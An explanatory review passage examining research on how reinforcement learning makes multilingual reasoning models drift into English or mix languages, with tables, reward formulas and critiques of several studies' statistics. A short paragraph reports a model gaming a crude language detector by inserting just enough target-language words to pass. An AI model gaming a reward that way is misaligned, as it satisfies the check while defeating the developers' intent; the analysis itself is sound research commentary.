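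So drift seems to require both a real advantage for English and enough English rollouts to reveal it, which is consistent with the formula for a group's English sum. This explanation fits the results better than a ranking of languages by the amount of text on the web, but it was formed after seeing the results of only a handful of runs. Accuracy on English questions is also only a proxy for how well English reasoning works on questions in another language. A proper test would measure English's advantage and the frequency of English rollouts for each model before training, then predict which runs will drift.

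Chance may also play a part, as Park and colleagues give one result for each combination of model and language. Each successful English rollout makes further English rollouts more likely, so a small early difference could decide whether a run switches to English before it ends. Llama's Ukrainian run would have looked much more stable if they had stopped it after 100 steps.

The largest of these models has eight billion parameters, but the main runs used models of at most three billion because the researchers had limited computing hardware. The larger runs show that drift is not limited to the very smallest models. It is less clear whether a much bigger model would drift less. Such a model might reason nearly as well in Ukrainian as in English, in which case switching to English would earn it little extra reward.

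### Harder problems, wider sampling and other subjects

Qwen seemed to avoid language drift in Korean when it was trained on GSM8K alone. Park and colleagues then added about 7,000 Korean-translated problems of varying difficulty from SimpleRL-Zoo, a harder collection. The Korean share of Qwen's words fell from 94.0% to 14.5% on GSM8K questions and from 86.5% to 2.1% on MATH500. Accuracy rose slightly on GSM8K, from 43.1% to 47.5%, and much more on MATH500, from 27.1% to 46.7%.

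They conclude that harder material can trigger a collapse in a language that otherwise looks stable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first version of the paper gives the GSM8K-only results after 1,000 steps and the mixed results after 2,000. After 1,000 steps, the mixed run had a Korean share of 89% on GSM8K and 69% on MATH500, compared with 94.3% and 88.0% for the GSM8K-only run. The harder problems had already made a difference by then, but most of the collapse came in the second thousand steps. The same table has no GSM8K-only result after 2,000 steps, so some of the collapse may be due to longer training.

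Harder problems may favour English because the model already uses more of it when answering them. After training on GSM8K alone, 10.9% of Qwen's words were English when it answered Korean MATH500 questions, against 3.6% on the easier GSM8K questions. If the added problems resembled MATH500, its answers to them would have contained about three times as much English for the reward to reinforce. The scores don't clearly show that Qwen's weakness in Korean matters more on harder problems. Before training, its lead in English over Korean was 28 points on MATH500 and 35 on GSM8K.

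Park and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, using Korean translations of written solutions. After training on both collections, Qwen still wrote 96.8% of its words in Korean on GSM8K questions and scored 42.5%. On MATH500 it scored 30.9%, almost 16 points below the model that had switched to English. Qwen could therefore train on the difficult problems without switching to English when the solutions it imitated were in Korean. It's less clear how much of the 16-point gap came from reasoning in English, because the training methods also differed. Reinforcement learning on the harder mix with a reward for Korean would separate the effect of language from that of training method.

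Wider sampling, which makes rollouts more varied, also encouraged drift. This makes sense if a shortage of English rollouts keeps some runs stable, since more variety gives English more chances to appear and succeed. It would also help explain how two laboratories could train the same model on the same questions and disagree about whether it drifts.

Models that had drifted toward English on arithmetic also did so on general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training. The habit also spread beyond the training prompts in Wu and colleagues' English-only baseline. This can happen even if English is no better for questions about history or biology.

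### What a drifted model had learned

OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on Chinese questions rose by 33.6 points, while the model almost stopped writing in Chinese. It may have become better at mathematics, or learned to apply its existing English ability to Chinese questions. Park and colleagues gave the model each GSM8K test problem in both English and Chinese, before and after its Chinese training.

| | Right in both languages | Right only in English | Right only in Chinese |
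|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 35.8% | 3.1% |
| After training | 79.7% | 9.9% | 3.6% |

When the trained model solved a problem in Chinese, it also solved the English version 95.7% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the model handles Chinese questions with its stronger English reasoning.

The 95.7% is weak evidence for that, because the same figure was already 93.7% before training, when the model still reasoned mostly in Chinese. The figure is high mainly because the trained model solved 89.6% of all the English questions. Even if success in the two languages were unrelated, the model would have solved the English versions of about 90% of the problems it solved in Chinese.

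The middle column is more informative. Before training, more than a third of the problems were ones the model could solve in English but not in Chinese, and training cut this to a tenth. Of the problems it could solve in English, the share it could also solve in Chinese rose from 56% to 89%. Its final score in Chinese, 83.3%, is close to the 82.2% it scored in English before training. Training would have produced about this result if it had only taught the model to treat a Chinese question as an English one.

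The model's score on English questions still rose by more than seven points, so it learned some mathematics or at least became more reliable at it. Its Chinese reasoning could have improved, stayed the same or worsened. The test can't show which, because Park and colleagues asked the questions in two languages but, unlike Wu and colleagues, did not make the model reason in the language of the question.

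### An attempt to bring back Korean

Park and colleagues describe collapse as largely irreversible, citing a further run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its much larger R1 model. They trained it with GRPO on Korean GSM8K to encourage it to reason in Korean, but its share of Korean words fell steeply.

This doesn't show that the drift is irreversible. The description of the run doesn't mention a reward for Korean, and other models had drifted when trained on Korean questions with a reward only for correctness. The fall also means the model was still writing a fair amount of Korean when the run began, so it hadn't fully collapsed.

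A real test would start from a model like the Ukrainian-trained Llama, which wrote 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian, and try to restore the language with a language reward or Ukrainian solutions to imitate. Reward alone might fail if the model never writes any Ukrainian. A few worked solutions in Ukrainian could get around that, as could an explicit instruction like the prefix that worked for Wu and colleagues.

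### Rewards and filters that kept Ukrainian

The most useful runs for judging what English contributes are those that prevented the switch. Park and colleagues went back to Llama-3.2-3B and Ukrainian GSM8K and tried two language rewards. The first, like DeepSeek's, pays in proportion to the target word ratio:

r_total = r_correct + λ × (target word ratio)

Here r_correct is the usual reward for a correct answer, and λ, the weight on language, is 0.5. A correct answer wholly in Ukrainian gets a reward of 1.5, a correct one in English gets 1, and a wrong one in Ukrainian gets 0.5.

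The second reward replaces the sliding scale with a threshold:

r_total = r_correct + λ × 1[target word ratio ≥ 0.5 and length > 10]

The bracket equals 1 if at least half the words are in the target language and the response has more than ten words, not counting formulas. Otherwise it equals 0. The minimum length stops the model from earning the bonus with just a few words of Ukrainian.

A third method leaves the reward unchanged and filters the rollouts. If at least half of a rollout's words are English, the program discards it and samples another, until the group is full. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes English solutions. The filtering takes extra computing time, which grows with the number of discarded rollouts.

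| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Proportional language reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Threshold language reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discarding English rollouts | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

All three methods prevented the collapse, but each lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. The researchers consider discarding English rollouts the best compromise, though its lead is small. With about 1,300 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the three methods are hard to tell apart.

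The size of the bonus determines how much better English has to perform before the reward favours it. If every rollout is wholly in one language, a bonus of λ for Ukrainian cancels an English lead of λ in success rate. With λ at 0.5, the reward would favour English only if its success rate were more than 50 percentage points higher, and its lead in the eight-rollout example from the first section is exactly 50 points. Llama's lead on English questions was only 26 points, so the bonus was easily large enough. It might not have been enough for the small OLMo model in Korean, where the lead was 64 points.

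A language bonus could also harm accuracy by training the model on language instead of correctness. Suppose all eight rollouts get a problem wrong, four with 90% of their words in Ukrainian and four with 96%. Under a correctness-only reward, the group would have no effect. With the proportional reward, the totals are 0.45 and 0.48, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Wrong and right answers get the same advantages under a correctness-only reward when half the group is correct. The model would learn to replace a few English words with Ukrainian ones but nothing about solving the problem. One remedy, which other researchers have used, is to give the language bonus only when the answer is correct.

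But the model probably lost accuracy because all three runs kept it from reasoning in English. Distraction doesn't seem to be the main cause. The threshold reward would have treated those eight rollouts alike, and the model trained with it was no more accurate. Discarding English rollouts involves no bonus, and the model still ended seven points short.

The original Ukrainian run raised accuracy by 17.1 points, of which the model achieved between 8.3 and 10 while staying in Ukrainian. Roughly half the improvement therefore came from practice unrelated to changing language, and the other half from using English. The first version of the paper reports that the language reward reduced the accuracy gain by up to about 30%, but these figures imply a reduction nearer 50%. The proportions could be quite different in another language, as Llama's strong gains in Thai suggest. In Korean, the proportional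 reward also preserved the language and reduced the gain.

Park and colleagues infer from this trade-off that the model "strategically" chooses English to maximise its reward. A higher success rate for English rollouts would be enough to explain the results without any strategy.

They also tried narrower sampling and a mixture of languages in the training questions. Narrower sampling makes English less likely to appear, but it also gives GRPO less varied responses to compare. Mixing languages might help if training in one language improves performance in the others, but Wu and colleagues' model drifted despite being trained in ten.

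## DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which mixed Chinese and English

Llama and OLMo models that drifted on Ukrainian questions ended up writing almost entirely in English. Reinforcement learning can also make a model mix two languages within one chain of thought. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model with 671 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model occasionally mixed English and Chinese in this way, which made its reasoning hard to read.

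DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model's pre-training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. This would explain why the model mixed these two languages rather than others, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning made the mixing more common. DeepSeek doesn't report how often R1-Zero mixed languages.

### DeepSeek's language consistency reward

For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

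DeepSeek added this ratio directly to the other rewards, and NAVER's researchers later gave it half as much weight. At full weight, a correct answer to a Chinese question with reasoning entirely in English scores 1 + 0, and a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese scores 0 + 1. The two tie, so the model has little to gain from switching completely to English. But if only 2% of the words are English, the reward falls by just 0.02, which hardly matters in a group where some rollouts are right and others wrong.

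To test the reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well on a maths benchmark, but the one trained with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

This experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later papers often cite it for that. Accuracy in maths didn't suffer, and a slight drop on a single coding benchmark could be chance. DeepSeek also ran the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, not on R1 itself. The decline in consistency without the reward is the more useful result, because it shows the reasoning language changing during training when no reward depended on it.

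A cruder language reward can be easier to game. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method in which a language detector gives each answer a pass or fail. When this reward was combined with a second one from a stronger model that judged the reasoning, the trained model often produced poor "target-language" text full of Chinese and English words. The paper attributes this to the model learning to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector. A word ratio at least lowers the reward for every foreign word, although it does not check whether the remaining words make sense.

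DeepSeek optimized R1 only for Chinese and English, and warns that R1 may reason and even reply in English when a question is in any other language.

### Language switching before and after reinforcement learning

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania looked for the training stage at which mixing appears. They gave MATH500 questions in Chinese and English to two families of models, one leading to DeepSeek-R1 and the other to QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. A program removed formulas, variable names and function names such as "sin" from each answer, then recorded every switch between Chinese characters and Latin letters.

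The table shows their results for Chinese questions. "Instruction-tuned" models have had supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

| Model | Stage | Answers with a switch | Switches per question | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
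| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview switched language in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese questions but in only 0.6% (three out of 500) of its answers to English ones. It therefore mixed English into Chinese far more often than Chinese into English. But English made up about 4% of its text on Chinese questions, so the model did most of its reasoning there in Chinese.

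Many of the switches were only a word or a phrase. In one Chinese answer, the model described division by zero with the English word "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese. It also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Some Chinese answers ended with the English heading "Final Answer", which is enough to count as a switch, so the 77.4% includes some very slight mixing. Occasionally the model switched entirely to English when it was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

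Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) triggers the mixing. The jump in mixing from the instruction-tuned Qwen model to QwQ-32B-Preview fits this, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, and in the published version of the paper the researchers call the claim preliminary.

The DeepSeek models allow a cleaner comparison because R1-Zero differs from its base model only in having been trained with reinforcement learning. The share of answers with a language switch fell from 32.2% in the base model to 10.9% in R1-Zero. The researchers disregard the base model's figure because that model tended to ramble and not stop. That is reasonable, but it leaves no usable starting point for R1-Zero. R1-Zero switched languages on only about 12 more questions out of 500 than the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a difference that could easily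 be chance.

A model can also learn to switch languages by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned two smaller models on its larger model's solutions, without using reinforcement learning on them, and they switched on 23.6% and 21.2% of the Chinese questions.

### Why R1-Zero seemed to mix less than R1

DeepSeek introduced its language reward to reduce mixing, yet R1 switched languages on more questions than R1-Zero. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding, which always chooses the model's most probable next token, may be responsible. If R1-Zero gives an English word a 10% chance at some point in a Chinese sentence, greedy decoding will never choose it, while random sampling will choose it one time in ten. DeepSeek used random sampling in training and in its own tests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves and gives unstable results.

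But the Pennsylvania test used greedy decoding for R1 as well. Greedy decoding could explain the reversal only if English was often the most likely continuation for R1 at the points where it switched, but the second most likely for R1-Zero. Sampling several answers from both models at the same temperature would test this.

The reversal also depends on how mixing is measured. R1-Zero switched less often, but 0.82% of its tokens were outside Chinese, compared with 0.38% for R1. R1 answers with any mixing contained about 16 switches on average, compared with two for R1-Zero. So R1 probably inserted many short English phrases, while R1-Zero wrote fewer but longer English passages.

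Some of R1-Zero's answers may have been entirely in English. Such answers would not count as mixed because they never switch languages, even though they have drifted completely to English. Four such answers among the 500 would account for nearly all of R1-Zero's non-Chinese tokens. DeepSeek's reward penalizes long English passages far more than isolated English words, so it could have removed the passages from R1 and left many of the words.

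### Did mixed-language answers score higher?

If GRPO spreads mixing because mixed answers are more often correct, that advantage should be visible during training. Li, Xin and colleagues looked for it in Tina-Open-RS1, which other researchers had trained with GRPO from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the R1 family. They gave a set of English MATH500 questions to copies of the model saved at seven points in training, and compared the answers that switched language with those that didn't.

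| Training step | Answers with a switch | Average score with a switch | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | (none) |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | (none) |

At the first four points, answers with a switch scored 14 to 26 percentage points higher than those without one. A quarter of the answers contained a switch at the start, so GRPO had many examples to reinforce. This is the most direct evidence so far of the selection effect in the eight-rollout example, except that here it favored mixed answers instead of English ones.

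The evidence is still thin, since all the figures in the table are consistent with a sample of just 128 answers per checkpoint. With samples this small, the mixed answers' leads at steps 0 and 400 could be chance, but their leads of about 25 points at steps 600 and 800 are harder to dismiss. At step 1,200 the single-language answers were ahead, although the paper describes mixed answers as consistently better. That reversal is probably based on just 18 single-language answers, 11 of them correct. If it was real, correctness can't explain why mixing kept rising to 100%.

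GRPO compares answers to the same question, and the paper describes its scores as relative to the group average. But at every checkpoint, the relative scores for mixed and single-language answers imply exactly the same average, so they seem to be relative to the average over all answers to all questions. If the model switched languages more on easy questions, mixed answers would look better even if switching gave no advantage on any one question. The comparison could also be biased against mixed answers, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched more in its longer answers, which tended to be for harder problems. Comparing mixed and single-language answers to each question separately would settle this.

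The questions were also in English, so any mixing with Chinese was a move away from English. The researchers report only whether an answer contained a switch, not how much it mixed. The results support the idea that GRPO can reinforce language mixing, but they don't measure whether English has an advantage on questions in other languages, or show that switching caused the better scores. A longer answer gives the model more chances both to include a foreign word and to correct a mistake, so mixing could have spread along with careful checking.

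### Forcing the model to stay in Chinese

Li, Xin and colleagues tested whether switching languages itself helps by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from doing it. Before the model chose each token, their program set the probability of every English token to zero but still allowed mathematical notation. If the model was about to write "undefined", for example, it had to pick a Chinese token instead.

Blocking English lowered accuracy on Chinese MATH500 questions by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017 in a paired test). If the test was two-sided, the size of the drop and the p-value imply that about 54 answers went from right to wrong and about 26 from wrong to right.

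Some of the loss may come from the method. A model that has learned to write an English word at a certain point may continue badly when forced to write something else, even if it could reason just as well in Chinese with some training. The researchers acknowledge this problem. But NAVER's Llama runs that stayed in Ukrainian throughout training also ended up less accurate, so the method probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

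The result reversed on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to switch. It also scored higher on the Chinese versions of these questions (87.7%) than on the English ones (84.3%). Yet when it was free to switch, it did so in 63% of its Chinese answers. The researchers attribute this to a general habit of switching to English, which helps on most problems but hurts on these. The reversal also shows that blocking English does not always do serious damage by itself.

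On the much harder AIME problems, the model solved 53.3% of the English versions and 36.7% of the Chinese ones, although all of its Chinese answers mixed languages. The difference is only five problems out of 30, but it suggests that adding English to a Chinese answer may not help as much as working on the problem in English.

### A probe that decides when to switch

Li, Xin and colleagues then tried to keep the helpful switches and remove the harmful ones. For thousands of points in the model's answers, they generated one continuation with a switch and one without. They counted a switch as helpful if only the continuation with the switch reached the right answer, harmful if only the one without it did, and neutral if both had the same result. They also included artificial switches at points where the model was likely to continue in either language.

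On MATH500, about 80% of nearly 12,000 switches were neutral, 10.5% were helpful and 9.2% were harmful. The near balance between helpful and harmful switches is a reason for caution, because changing any word early in a long solution can change the rest, sometimes turning a wrong answer into a right one by luck. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym would show how often that happens, but the researchers did not run this comparison.

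They used the labels to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a switch will help. While the model writes, the probe can block a switch or force one. On questions not used to train the probe, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of up to 6.25 points, which came from the best of five random splits of the Gaokao data.

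The Gaokao gain is about one extra correct answer per test, which is too small to show that the probe works. About two-thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao questions pushed the model towards English, even though restricting the model to Chinese had also raised its score. If both gains are real, English helps at some points in these solutions, and the model is poor at choosing when to use it.

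### Choosing the script of the reasoning

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Wang, Lange and colleagues applied a similar restriction to more languages. They blocked whole scripts, such as Latin or Han (Chinese characters), during the reasoning but not in the final answer. They tested models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives average accuracy for three models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

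| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% |

Blocking English lowered scores on Chinese puzzles by only one point, compared with 5.6 points in the Pennsylvania experiment. The effect may have been smaller because the models switched languages less often. A 32-billion-parameter model of this kind switched on only about a fifth of Chinese MATH500 questions, far fewer than QwQ-32B-Preview. Logic puzzles may also depend less on English technical terms. Mixing English into Chinese reasoning therefore does not always bring a large benefit.

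In the other three languages, the models mixed languages when free to choose, and did much better when confined to the Latin script, which in practice probably means English. So mixing was not the best available strategy for these puzzles, and the models' training had not taught them to switch completely when that would have helped. Unfinished answers may explain part of the Hindi gain, because the 70-billion-parameter model failed to reach a final answer in about a quarter of its unrestricted Hindi attempts, and these counted as wrong. They can't explain all of it, since the model's accuracy rose by 38 points under the Latin restriction.

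Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal processing with the logit lens, which shows the token each layer would predict if it were the last. On Hindi puzzles, Latin-script tokens dominated nearly all the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its written reasoning. The researchers take this to mean that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. The correlations are high, but each is based on only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty would correlate. A stronger test would be to change the internal representations and see whether the written language changes too.

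Differences in question difficulty also make it harder to compare mixed and unmixed answers. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) analyses more than 80,000 chains of thought and finds that correct answers tend to have mostly English reasoning, accurate switches and a more even mix of languages, while wrong ones tend to switch very frequently. Frequent switching could disrupt the reasoning, or hard questions could cause both the switches and the mistakes, since Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder puzzles in most of the models and languages they tested.

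## Two studies that varied the language of training questions

A training question in German gives a model practice in understanding German and usually leads it to reason in German too, at least at first. Either effect could change what the model learns. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on the same problems in different languages and did not restrict the reasoning language in their main runs. Dobler and colleagues, at Apple, varied the question language and also rewarded reasoning in a chosen language. Their results suggest that the reasoning language usually matters more for accuracy than the question language. The large exception is hard maths, where the language of the training questions determined whether some models kept their existing skill.

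### Better results from German questions than from English ones

Huang and colleagues, at Westlake and Zhejiang universities, started from Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small pre-trained model. A larger Qwen model translated about 8,000 GSM8K training problems into each training language, and DeepSeek-V3 checked the translations. Each GRPO run used problems in one language, and the researchers then tested the model on MGSM in ten languages.

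| Training questions | English test questions | German test questions | Average over ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| English | 85.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Chinese | 86.1% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
| Spanish | 89.3% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| Russian | 87.5% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| French | 89.3% | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Japanese | 88.1% | 78.8% | 70.9% |
| German | 91.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

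Training on English questions gave the lowest average, 8.8 points below training on German questions. More than half of that gap comes from the Russian, Thai and Bengali test questions. Training on a mix of English, Chinese and German questions, the same size in total as the other sets, gave an average of 68.1%.

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems showed no such pattern. Its averages ranged from 45.2% to 47.6% across languages. The researchers conclude that translation quality can't explain the advantage of non-English questions. That seems reasonable, since badly translated problems should have affected both kinds of training.

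The size of the advantage is less certain. Each score is an average of six tests of a trained model, but there seems to have been only one training run per language, and some runs went badly. In one, the model had 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning in English, and its average score then fell from 39.4% to 32.7% during reinforcement learning. In the equivalent Chinese and German runs, the average rose above 62%.

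Training on German questions also led to higher scores than training on English ones for two other models, by 5.3 points for SmolLM3-3B-Base and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Chinese questions were only 0.2 points ahead of English ones. Huang and colleagues describe this model's results as highly consistent with those of the smaller model discussed earlier, but the German lead is less than a quarter as large.

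They also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a larger collection of about 45,000 problems per language and tested it on MMath500, a multilingual version of MATH500. Across six languages, the German-trained model averaged 61.4%, the Chinese-trained one 61.3% and the English-trained one 55.7%. But on the English questions their scores were close, at 62.8%, 63.3% and 62.7% respectively. The three models seem to have learned about the same amount of mathematics, and the English-trained one fell behind only on questions in other languages.

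### What the German-trained model wrote

The reasoning languages of these three models explain most of the difference. The table shows how often each model answered MMath500 questions in the language of the question, and a score for its overall use of English.

| Training questions | Chinese questions answered in Chinese | German questions answered in German | English-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
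| None (before training) | 91.4% | 94.5% | 0.228 |
| English | 89.0% | 96.2% | 0.294 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.873 |
| German | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.819 |

To score English use, another language model listed up to three main languages in each response. The response scored 1 if English was listed first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. The test questions were split evenly among six languages, including English, so a model that always answered in the question's language would average about 0.17.

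Training on German questions had therefore made the model stop answering in German, while training on English questions had not. Huang and colleagues call this "language inconsistency" and attribute the higher scores to the model's linguistic flexibility. The scores in the last column suggest that the model was less flexible and had a nearly general habit of reasoning in English.

One example is a German question about a school club's cake sale. The trained model answers in English, apart from the German word "Kekse" for biscuits, and correctly finds a profit of $78. A version trained to stay in German overcounts the income from biscuits by $18 and undercounts the income from cupcakes by $20, so it arrives at $76.

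The group comparisons in GRPO can explain why only non-English questions caused the switch. When the training question is in English, nearly all the sampled answers are too, so there is no group in which English answers score higher than German ones. With German questions, about 5% of the untrained model's answers were in some other language, so more than a third of groups of eight would contain at least one such answer. The untrained model solved 49.1% of the MMath500 questions in English and 16.3% in German, so any English answers probably had a considerable advantage.

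On this account, training on non-English questions produced better scores because it caused the model to drift to English, whatever language it was later tested in. But drift can't explain everything in the MGSM results. The German-trained model led by 5.2 points even on English questions, which both models would have answered in English. That lead is only 13 of the 250 questions, and it nearly disappeared on MMath500, so it may partly be luck. The language figures come only from the MMath500 models, so we can infer what the MGSM models probably did, but it wasn't measured.

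The results for the model fine-tuned on English solutions also support this. According to the language scores, it used almost no German, French or Spanish, although half the questions were in those languages. It scored 56% to 57% on them, close to its 59.7% in English. On Chinese and Japanese questions, which it seems to have answered mostly in those languages, it scored 33.6% and 18.1%. It beat the English-trained reinforcement learning model on German questions, by 56.0% to 50.9%. However, according to the consistency figures, it answered 83.7% of German questions in German, which conflicts with the language scores. Its accuracy fits the language scores much better.

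### Keeping the model in German and Chinese

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of making the model stay in the question's language. One was an instruction in the prompt, during both training and testing. The other added a language reward to that instruction:

r_overall = 0.5 × r_accuracy + 0.5 × r_consistency

The consistency term was positive if a classifier found that the answer's main language matched the question's, and negative otherwise. The table shows results for the model trained on German questions.

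| Method | German questions answered in German | Accuracy on German questions | Chinese questions answered in Chinese | Accuracy on Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.0% | 60.7% | 4.8% | 61.4% |
| Instruction | 0.0% | 60.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Instruction and reward | 99.9% | 49.3% | 99.8% | 51.9% |

Accuracy fell only where the reasoning language changed. The instruction did not change the language of the answers to German questions, and accuracy on them stayed the same. It switched about half of the answers to Chinese questions into Chinese, which lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The reward switched nearly all the rest, which lowered accuracy by another 4.1 points. Accuracy on English questions, where the model did not have to switch languages, stayed between 62.4% and 63.8%.

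The German-trained model's average over all six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0% with the instruction and reward. For the Chinese-trained model, the instruction alone restored the question's language, and the average fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. With the reward added, the average was 53.9%.

These losses may overstate how much reasoning in German or Chinese lowers accuracy, because the language reward could interfere with learning mathematics. If a language match earns 1 point, any penalty for a mismatch makes a wrong answer in German worth more than a right answer in English. The problem should fade once all the rollouts are in German and the language term cancels out. Still, the model trained to reason in German scored 49.3% on German questions, slightly less than the model trained only on English questions, which also answered the German ones in German.

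The constrained model could still solve many of the problems, but less reliably. With six attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@6) fell from 78.2% to 73.6%, about half the drop in average accuracy.

They also trained models with the opposite instruction and reward, which encouraged reasoning outside the question's language. These models averaged 60.0% with German training questions and 58.5% with Chinese ones, slightly below the unconstrained models. Huang and colleagues infer that letting a model choose its language works better than forcing it toward or away from the question's language. But the unconstrained models had almost completely stopped reasoning in German and Chinese without this reward, so it had little left to change, and differences of one to three points between single runs are weak evidence.

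### Sampling and semantic shift

Huang and colleagues offer two other explanations for their results. The first is that reinforcement learning lets a model explore its own solutions, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes it copy someone else's. To test this, they sampled ten answers per question from a model trained by reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones and used them for fine-tuning. With German questions, this gave an MGSM average of 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for fine-tuning on the translated solutions and 71.5% for reinforcement learning.

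Fine-tuning on the sampled answers therefore recovered about four-fifths of the advantage of reinforcement learning. But if the German-trained model behaved as it did on MMath500, most of those answers were in English. Imitating them would have taught the new model to answer German questions in English, so the comparison mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of language. Fine-tuning only on correct answers written in German would separate the two effects.

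They also measured how varied the untrained model's answers were in six languages. English answers were the most predictable and the most similar to one another, while German answers were the least similar. They suggest that this uncertainty led the model to try English or mixed-language reasoning during training on German questions.

When the six languages are ranked from most to least similar answers, their MGSM averages after training follow the same order, except that Chinese and Spanish swap places. NAVER's researchers also saw more drift when rollouts were more varied. However, ranking the languages by the untrained model's accuracy gives nearly the same order. A model that is weak in a language may both produce more varied answers in it and have more to gain from switching to English, and six languages are too few to separate these effects.

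The second explanation concerns "semantic shift", a change in the model's internal representations. The researchers recorded the model's last-layer activations for the same questions before and after training, then reduced them to two dimensions. The centre of the activations moved 2.255 units with English training and 1.753 with German training. The researchers argue that German training preserved more of the multilingual reasoning structure from pre-training.

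By this measure, the model trained to stay in German moved 1.908 units, less than the English-trained model, but was less accurate. A second measure follows accuracy more closely, but its values differ by only about 1% across the five models. The researchers did not alter the representations directly to see whether accuracy changed, so the shift could be a by-product of training. The evidence that the reasoning language affects accuracy is much stronger, because they changed the language and accuracy changed with it.

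### Nine models with a rewarded reasoning language

Dobler and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each in a base version and a version with further training, along with SmolLM3-3B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They trained each model separately on questions in each of eleven languages, and once on a mixture of all eleven.

The questions came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles and problems at adjustable difficulty. The training set had 62 kinds of task, including fractions, mazes and small sudokus. The researchers left out tasks that contained a lot of English. A task became harder once the model had succeeded in more than 70% of its last 32 attempts at it. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step.

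A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for the required format and half a point for reasoning in the rewarded language, which was English in some runs and the language of the question in others. A wrong answer earned nothing, whatever its language.

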